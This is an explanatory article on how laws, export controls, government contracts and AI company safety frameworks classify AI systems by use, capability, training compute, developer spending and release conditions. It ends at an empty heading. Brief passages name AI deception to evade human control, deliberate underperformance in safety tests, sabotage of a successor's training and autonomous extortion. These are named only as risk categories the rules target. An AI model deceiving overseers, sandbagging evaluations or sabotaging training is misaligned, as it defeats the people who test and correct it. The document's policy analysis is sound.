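# Classifying AI by capability, and how the definitions spread into contracts, export controls and security rules

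## What are the main ways of classifying an AI system in law?

Classifying an AI system in law means placing it in a category to which a legislature, government agency or buyer has attached duties. A company whose product falls in the category may have to test it, report on it, apply for an export licence or accept special contract terms. Products outside the category are exempt from that rule's duties, however risky they are. Early AI laws mostly classified systems by their use, such as hiring, lending or policing. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have added categories based on what a model can do, or on a measurable stand-in for capability, usually the amount of computation used to train it. Export controls, security guidance and government contracts also classify AI, sometimes by capability and sometimes by other features.

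A legal rule's scope determines which cases it applies to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) splits scope into four parts: what a rule covers, whom it covers, where it applies and when. A court has to settle these before it can decide whether anyone broke the rule, so a small difference in wording can remove a duty altogether. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly, putting them in orbit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites this loophole as a warning about badly chosen legal terms.

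Schuett considers "AI" a poor term for classifying systems in law. He tested existing definitions against six requirements for a legal definition, which should not include too much, exclude too much, or be imprecise, and should be understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. The definitions clearly met only the last requirement. Most of them cover game-playing programs, for example, which hardly need regulating. Schuett thought even the definition in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act was an "empty shell", because its substance was in the annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk applications. Lawmakers need a feature that distinguishes the AI systems they want to regulate from the rest.

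An invented example makes the options easier to compare. A company trains one general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Training takes 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The company spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its tests show that the model can find and exploit security flaws in many kinds of software. Employers buy the model to screen CVs and rank job applicants, and software firms buy it as a coding assistant. The company also puts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, online for anyone to download. All the paying customers are private businesses.

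### How a definition takes effect

In a statute, the legislature defines a term and attaches duties and penalties to it. Changing the definition takes another act of the legislature, so legislatures often choose a broad one and let an agency fill in the detail. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives an example from energy law. Congress had regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy specified that the term meant motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so a legislature that wants an agency to define "frontier model", a common label for the most capable models of the day, is now safer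 giving it that power expressly.

An export control list describes goods, software or technology by their technical characteristics, and an exporter whose item matches an entry needs a licence to send it to certain destinations. US controls in the 1990s initially set the threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That figure measures speed, whereas the operation counts in AI laws are totals for a whole training run. Separate rules cover the buyer's intended use. A list entry that described the example model's weights would apply whether the foreign customer wanted to rank CVs or write code.

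A procurement clause binds only the companies that sign the contract, and sometimes their suppliers. Early in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, circulated a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft opened with definitions, and contracting officials had to insert it in contracts for AI capabilities. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies only when the government is buying a product in which a large language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply if the contractor uses such a model only on its own internal systems. Where the clause applies, the main contractor must impose it on subcontractors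 that handle the data, a requirement lawyers call a flow-down. The example company has no duties under this clause while its customers are private. If it sold the same coding assistant to a federal agency that fed in government data, the clause would apply.

A security guideline describes a class of systems and recommends protections for them, but sets no penalty for ignoring its recommendations. It gains legal force when a law or contract refers to it. The GSA clause refers to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, when it defines an "Open-LLM Component". The definition covers freely licensed software and follows the catalogue's treatment of open-source software. Wording from general computer security therefore helps determine which contract terms apply to a supplier of AI components.

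### Models and systems

All these instruments have to specify what they cover, which for AI may be a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those parameters. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. The CV screener in the example consists of the model, written instructions to score applicants against a job description, a page for uploading CVs and perhaps a filter that removes names. The coding assistant has identical parameters, but its instructions are different, and it has a connection to the programmer's editor and permission to run code. People who download the model have only the model until somebody builds a system around it.

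The boundary between model and system matters because the duties on either side of it can fall on different companies. The EU AI Act, for instance, separates providers of models from providers of systems. Sun and colleagues also collect disputes in which the boundary came up. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The service came back once OpenAI had added disclosures, but the data may have stayed in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it. The face-recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. That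 case is weaker evidence because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, Clearview's mixed results across countries came mainly from differences in privacy law.

In practice, the line between a model and the system built around it is not fixed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that ability depends partly on the software around a model and on the computing power available while it runs. Models like OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reliably do better on many tasks when they have more time. So a coding assistant may be able to do things that the bare model cannot. Developers also keep changing models after release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares some of these updates to new features and others to bug fixes. A rule that applies to "the model" therefore needs a test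 for when an update has produced a different one.

### The bases of classification

Schuett sorts the features a law can use to classify an AI system into three groups: how the system is made, what it is used for and what it can do. Later laws and proposals also classify systems by who made them and the conditions under which people get them.

**Use-based classification** sorts a system by the sector or purpose it serves. Until March 2025, Texas lawmakers considered such a bill, HB 1709, which treated employment decisions as high-risk. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users other than small businesses. The EU AI Act also lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The CV screener clearly falls within such a category and the coding assistant does not, but the boundaries are not always clear. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that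 the Texas bill could conceivably have covered an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description.

**Capability-based classification** sorts a model or system by what it can do, whatever the company sells it for. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models that performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. It covered them even if the developer had added safeguards. Its examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A capability test can also be relative. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU AI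 Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models instead of a fixed figure.

**Proxy.** Capability is hard to measure, and nobody can test a model before it exists, so many rules rely on a proxy threshold, a cutoff in a measurable quantity that stands in for capability. The usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, often written in FLOP. According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 have high-impact capabilities. The example model exceeds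 both general thresholds.

**Developer.** Entity-based classification applies to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The example company spends $3 billion, so it qualifies. Its duties could then include matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how it protects its algorithmic secrets or vets new staff.

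**Conditions.** Some rules depend on how a developer releases a model, what data the model handles or how many people use it. The number of registered users is one factor under the EU AI Act. The GSA clause depends on whether a model handles government data, and some of its terms depend on how open the model is. The clause defines an "open-weight" model as one with public parameters but no public training code or data, and a "fully open" model as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all open to inspection.

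A law could also classify models directly by risk, which is even harder to measure than capability. Or it could classify them by novelty, just as US chemicals law treats any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list as new.

Legislatures often combine bases for classification, and joining them with "or" covers more systems than joining them with "and". California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used "or" in one version and "and" in another. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have included later models that reached that performance with less computing. The final version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, so large models would have dropped out once cheaper computing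 brought their training cost below that amount.

### One model, three classifications

The table shows how one rule of each kind applies to the example: a use-based rule that treats hiring as high-risk, a capability rule about cyberattacks, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer threshold of $1 billion, and conditions about how people get the model and whether it handles government data.

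| | Use | Capability | Proxy | Developer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | High-risk (hiring) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Sold as a finished product, no government data |
| Coding assistant | Not high-risk | Covered | Covered | Covered | Sold as a finished product, no government data |
| Download | No use fixed yet | Covered | Covered | Covered | Released as open weights, no government data |

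Only the use column changes between the CV screener and the coding assistant. The other columns describe the model, its maker or the way it reaches customers, and the company changed none of these when it gave the product a new interface and market. A condition about personal data would probably also separate the two, since CVs contain so much of it. Both the use-based rule and the capability rule can give results that look odd. The coding assistant is not classed as high-risk under the use-based rule, although the model's dangerous ability is in software. The capability rule gives the CV screener the same label as the coding assistant, even if the screener's interface accepts only CVs.

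If the company releases the weights, the use column stays empty because the company has chosen no purpose for them. The hiring rules apply if somebody later builds a CV screener on the download. Downloaders can also train the model further. Under the final text of SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The form of release can also matter to a later buyer. A federal contractor that builds on a fully open model need not pass the GSA clause's foreign-control requirements down the supply chain, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models like the one in the example, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

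## Why did regulators add capability to rules based on use?

The EU AI Act now sorts AI by both use and capability, but the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted it by use alone. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing in the series EU Legislation in Progress, described the proposal as focused on the "specific utilisation" of AI systems and the associated risks. The proposal would have banned a few kinds of system and allowed a wide range of "high-risk" ones onto the market if they met certain requirements. A system's category depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier has in mind and describes in the instructions. Unlike a CV screener, a general-purpose model has no intended purpose until somebody builds a product on it, and the 2021 proposal had no category for such models.

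### From exemption to a separate class

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, which Slovenia was chairing in late 2021. Slovenia's compromise text of that November, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), exempted general-purpose systems. Under a new Article 52a, these systems had no intended purpose in the law's sense, so selling or using one triggered no requirements. A firm that turned another company's model into a hiring tool would have had all the duties of a high-risk provider, while the company that trained the model would have had none, despite knowing far more about it.

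The governments had changed their minds by December 2022, when they adopted a common position. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) reports that the position covered general-purpose technology that other firms could build into high-risk systems, such as image recognition software that ends up in live facial recognition. The high-risk rules would not apply to this technology directly. The Commission would first study the likely effects, then adopt secondary legislation on how the rules should apply. This approach was still based on use, because a general-purpose system mattered only for the high-risk uses it might later have.

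Even that went too far for BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, which objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". This is a fair description of the original proposal, because if risk comes from use, a law can't assign a risk level to a product with no fixed use. But some risks come from the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) points out that training creates a model's dangerous capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, yet examining any single application doesn't reveal them. The maker of a hiring tool has no reason to test whether the underlying model can help somebody build a weapon, and could do little about it anyway.

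The European Parliament's version of the AI Act put duties directly on providers of "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The definition was based on breadth and had no test of how good a model was at anything, so it covered modest foundation models as well as the most capable ones.

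Negotiators added the capability test in the last weeks of negotiation. On 28 November 2023 Spain, which by then held the Council's presidency, circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency observed that the governments and Parliament were regulating different parts of the supply chain but seemed to have the same concerns. The compromise set a few duties for all general-purpose models and more for a second class, models "with systemic risk". The draft definition justified the second class on the grounds that the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" when a company develops and releases them. A rule that applies only once a use is known would therefore come too late for these models.

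Under the November draft, a model could enter the higher class through its capabilities or its reach. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and significant reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final Act lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, which made the class larger, and no longer treated reach as a separate way to qualify. The draft's 10^26 figure also appears in Executive Order 14110, issued the month before the draft. The presidency's covering note doesn't explain the choice, so the match doesn't establish that the figure was borrowed from the order.

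### The two parts of the Act

The high-risk rules kept the use-based approach of 2021. Article 6 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, sets out two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The system must be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services.

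A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. A tool that only puts CVs into a standard format might therefore be exempt, but one that profiles applicants to rank them would not. None of these tests depends on how powerful the underlying model is.

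The Act's rules for general-purpose models classify them partly by capability. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Providers in this class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. An EU code of practice describes in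 more detail how they can meet these duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the level of high-impact capabilities is not fixed, and that the Commission expects it to rise as models improve. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it by secondary legislation, which Article 51 requires when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. The Act's text still has 10^25 as of July 2026. A model that was near the top at release can therefore fall well behind the leading models and remain above the threshold.

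### Contesting the label

A provider in that position can try to rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the Commission tells them in its guidelines to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must include the figure to two significant digits and an explanation of how the company calculated it.

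The provider can attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The guidelines call for supporting benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and strongly recommend adding details such as the model's size, architecture and training data. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The example model from the previous section, at 2 × 10^26, is twenty times the threshold, which would count against its provider.

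A provider cannot leave the class by showing that it has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests or has put filters around it, because the Commission treats such measures as part of complying with the duties. Executive Order 14110 likewise did not exempt models because of their safeguards. Filing an objection doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

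The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It judges the model by the criteria in Annex XIII, which include size, training data, benchmark results and the number of business and individual users. The November draft's figure of 10,000 business users became grounds in the annex for presuming a high impact on the market. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

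### Which models and modifications count

All of this applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines without a numerical threshold. They must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission thought it unworkable to list the tasks, so its guidelines offer a rough test: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The Commission had consulted on a different value, but revised it after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used for reference were non-commercial research projects and did not represent the models the Act is meant to cover.

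The type of output matters because, in the Commission's view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so gives it a wider range of abilities than any other medium. A weather model trained with 10^24 operations fails the test because it generates none of the listed outputs. Compute and output type are a quick screen, and actual ability decides the unusual cases. A speech transcription model trained with as many operations passes the screen because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do well. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations also counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable.

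Under the guidelines, updates by the original provider never create a new model. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes the provider makes, before or after release, count as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

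For the example model, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model cannot estimate how much compute went into the original, the guidelines instead use a third of the general threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Somewhat oddly, a company that spent 10^25 operations modifying the example model would become a provider with systemic-risk duties if the original developer had kept its compute secret, but not if the developer had published it. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

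The Act exempts open-source models from only some paperwork, and models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

These guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

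The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the main dates below, except the 2027 deadline for older models, which comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
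| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I |

The capability rules were added to the Act late, but they are already in force, while the high-risk rules are not. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the original general date as 2 August 2026, so the Annex III rules have been delayed by sixteen months. The European Commission gave practical reasons for the amendments, including that governments had been slow to appoint national authorities and that technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist yet.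 Its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, open for comment until June 2026, still start from intended purpose, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so the delay should not be read as a move away from rules based on use.

The European Commission can now demand information from providers of the most advanced models, test the models itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical talks with companies as its first choice and its formal powers as a fallback.

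The 2026 amendments also added capability to a part of the Act that had been about practices. The new bans, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibit selling a system intended to make the illegal images. They also prohibit selling one whose design, training, capabilities or features make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result, unless it has adequate safeguards. Safeguards cannot keep a model out of the systemic-risk class in this way. For those who use such a system but don't sell it, the ban depends only on purpose.

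### How far other jurisdictions have followed

Outside the EU the change is much smaller. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru. They call these "AI middle-powers", meaning places that have influence as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites with one set of search terms. They coded each provision from the primary text, using AI models for much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

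The search found 101 relevant documents, from statutes to strategy papers. Only 42 define general-purpose AI or something equivalent, such as generative AI. The team kept a document only if it defined such a class or dealt with risks specific to it, so the share across all AI rules must be lower. All of the twenty jurisdictions except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have at least one definition.

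Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition don't classify models by capability. They cover a model if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan, for instance, define only generative AI, and do so by its output. Only the EU and South Korea have what Schwab and colleagues call a capability trigger, meaning a numerical threshold such as training compute or parameter count. Such a threshold is closer to a proxy for capability than to a test of what a model can do. Both jurisdictions also let an authority designate a model.

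Definitions are scarcest in binding laws and regulations, where they would matter most. Of the twenty in the mapping, five define general-purpose AI or a similar class: the EU AI Act, South Korea's framework law and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard and a resolution on AI in Brazil's courts. The other fifteen impose duties without defining the class. Bans on what people do with a system also outnumber bans on what a system can do, by nearly four to one.

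These counts have limits. The team chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages its members could read, and it warns against generalising from them. It left out defence and national security, where governments may care most about capability. Its standard for a full definition comes partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU's top score is unsurprising. The finding about triggers depends less on that standard, because it only requires checking whether a text contains a numerical threshold.

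In Brazil, for example, binding rules still depend on the setting in which people use AI. The court resolution mentioned above defines general-purpose AI, but it places duties on the courts for the systems they adopt. A 2026 resolution on elections applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither requires the company that trained the model to assess its risks. A broader 2023 bill would put such duties on providers, but Brazil had not enacted it when the mapping closed.

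China regulates AI by type of service, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which describes three sets of rules from 2022 and 2023. Providers of recommendation algorithms must file them with the internet regulator and may not manipulate opinion. Services that synthesise media must verify users' real names and label AI-generated content. Generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" need a security assessment. Levy and Perl conclude that the classification depends mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse. That is a kind of capability, but it probably depends more on a service's audience and function than on the strength of its model, and they mention no compute threshold. Their account is a single paragraph in a paper about statistical certification, so it is weaker evidence than the Chinese rules themselves.

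All of these places still base rules on use as well as capability. South Korea's definitions combine a threshold with a test of how and where people use the model. In the EU, according to the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own general-purpose model into a system still has the duties for the model, in addition to those for the system. If the example company sells in the EU, it already has systemic-risk duties for its model, whichever product the model is in. From December 2027, it will have a second set of duties for the CV screener because of what employers do with it, but that set won't apply to the coding assistant.

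## How do AI companies define a dangerous capability?

AI companies define dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches those capabilities. These definitions are longer than the brief capability tests in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for extra safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds.

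The companies choose their own thresholds and revise them often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it still used the 2025 definition of a critical cyber capability to classify a new model. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

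### The parts of a threshold

A threshold combines six choices: the domain of harm, the people the model helps, the amount of help, the baseline for comparison, the severity of the harm and the safeguard that follows. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, which is how much more the novice can achieve with the model than with other tools. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model at this level needs stronger security during development, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it.

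| Part | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High level | Google DeepMind, first uplift level (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Chemical and biological weapons | Known chemical and biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Actor | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | A "novice" with basic relevant training | Actors with low to medium resources |
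| Uplift | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making one | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios |
| Baseline | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | Implied: the harm expected without the model |
| Severity | "Catastrophic damages" | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severe scale |
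| Safeguard | Filters, access controls, continual testing for ways round them, and security | High-standard security, and protection against misuse before release | Stronger security, and a reasoned safety case before release |

The baseline determines whether a threshold goes out of date. If a company compared each new model with everything already on the market, then once one model could help a novice make a weapon, the next model with the same ability would add nothing and would fall outside the category. Comparing models with what was available in a fixed year avoids this problem. Anthropic states no baseline in its threshold for known weapons, but for novel weapons it suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

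OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A model classified as High would keep that classification under the lower requirements.

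Both companies also have a higher threshold in this domain, which covers help to people with more expertise. Anthropic's applies to a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic assumes the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. OpenAI's threshold, called Critical, applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Helping experts is a harder test than helping novices, because the model has to supply knowledge that trained people lack.

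Google DeepMind's definition depends on how much additional harm is expected, and therefore on how likely people are to misuse the model as well as what it can do. None of the three companies sets a numerical threshold for the uplift itself, so two developers could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether the uplift was "significant" or "meaningful".

Only OpenAI puts a number on severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose "loss of control" category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. One extortion attempt could meet that description, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers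 harm on the scale of thousands of casualties. A company can therefore use more than one definition of dangerous AI behaviour at once.

### Cyberattacks and automated research

The frameworks differ more on cyber operations and on AI that does AI research.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
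| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost, or has substantially accelerated progress |

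The example company's model can find and exploit security flaws in many kinds of software. If those flaws are useful to a real attacker, the model is at least High under OpenAI's framework. The same ability crosses no threshold under Anthropic's policy, which has none for cyber operations. One company's thresholds are therefore a poor guide to the dangers the industry recognises. Anthropic may still have cyber safeguards, since it notes that it handles some other concerns through its usage policy.

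OpenAI decides which domains to include by checking whether a capability creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, not possible in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the capability must be measurable, a danger that nobody knows how to test for stays off the main list. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a second list, "Research Categories", which includes a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests.

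Models reach Anthropic's research threshold if they could fully substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). OpenAI's speed test for its Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. A company that progressed three times as fast because of AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test.

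The doubling test measures the progress of a whole field or company, which is an odd way to classify a model. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the test would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. A model that meets the threshold in a year of rising investment could therefore fall below it if investment were cut.

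One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends on use, so Anthropic labels the column "Capability or usage threshold". This threshold applies to AI systems that people "highly" rely on, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Even a very capable model would not meet it if kept away from sensitive systems. The concern is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successor.

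### Where the idea came from

Two academic papers from 2023 set out much of the reasoning behind companies' definitions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed testing general-purpose models for specific dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack, manipulation and help with weapons, and using the results to decide on training and release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Employees of AI companies helped write both papers, so the academic and corporate versions of the idea developed together.

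Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1, for work with microbes that rarely cause disease in healthy adults, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, and each level adds containment measures. Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

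The British government recommended a similar approach that autumn, which it called "responsible capability scaling". Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described this as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each threshold and being ready to pause if those measures were not in place. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, with four levels from low to critical. Conditions for halting development became common in company policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR stresses, however, that each policy is distinct.

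The biosafety analogy was imperfect from the start, because a biosafety level describes the laboratory and its precautions, whereas an ASL at first referred both to safeguards and to the models that needed them. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced separate capability thresholds and limited "ASL" to groups of safeguards, which brought the term closer to the meaning of a biosafety level. One model could then require stronger safeguards for one ability but not for another, which a single level for the whole model could not show.

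Anthropic has since moved away from numbered levels for future capabilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". After rewriting its policy in February 2026, it kept ASLs only for safeguards on existing models. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future capabilities, so it instead describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make.

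### How the thresholds have changed

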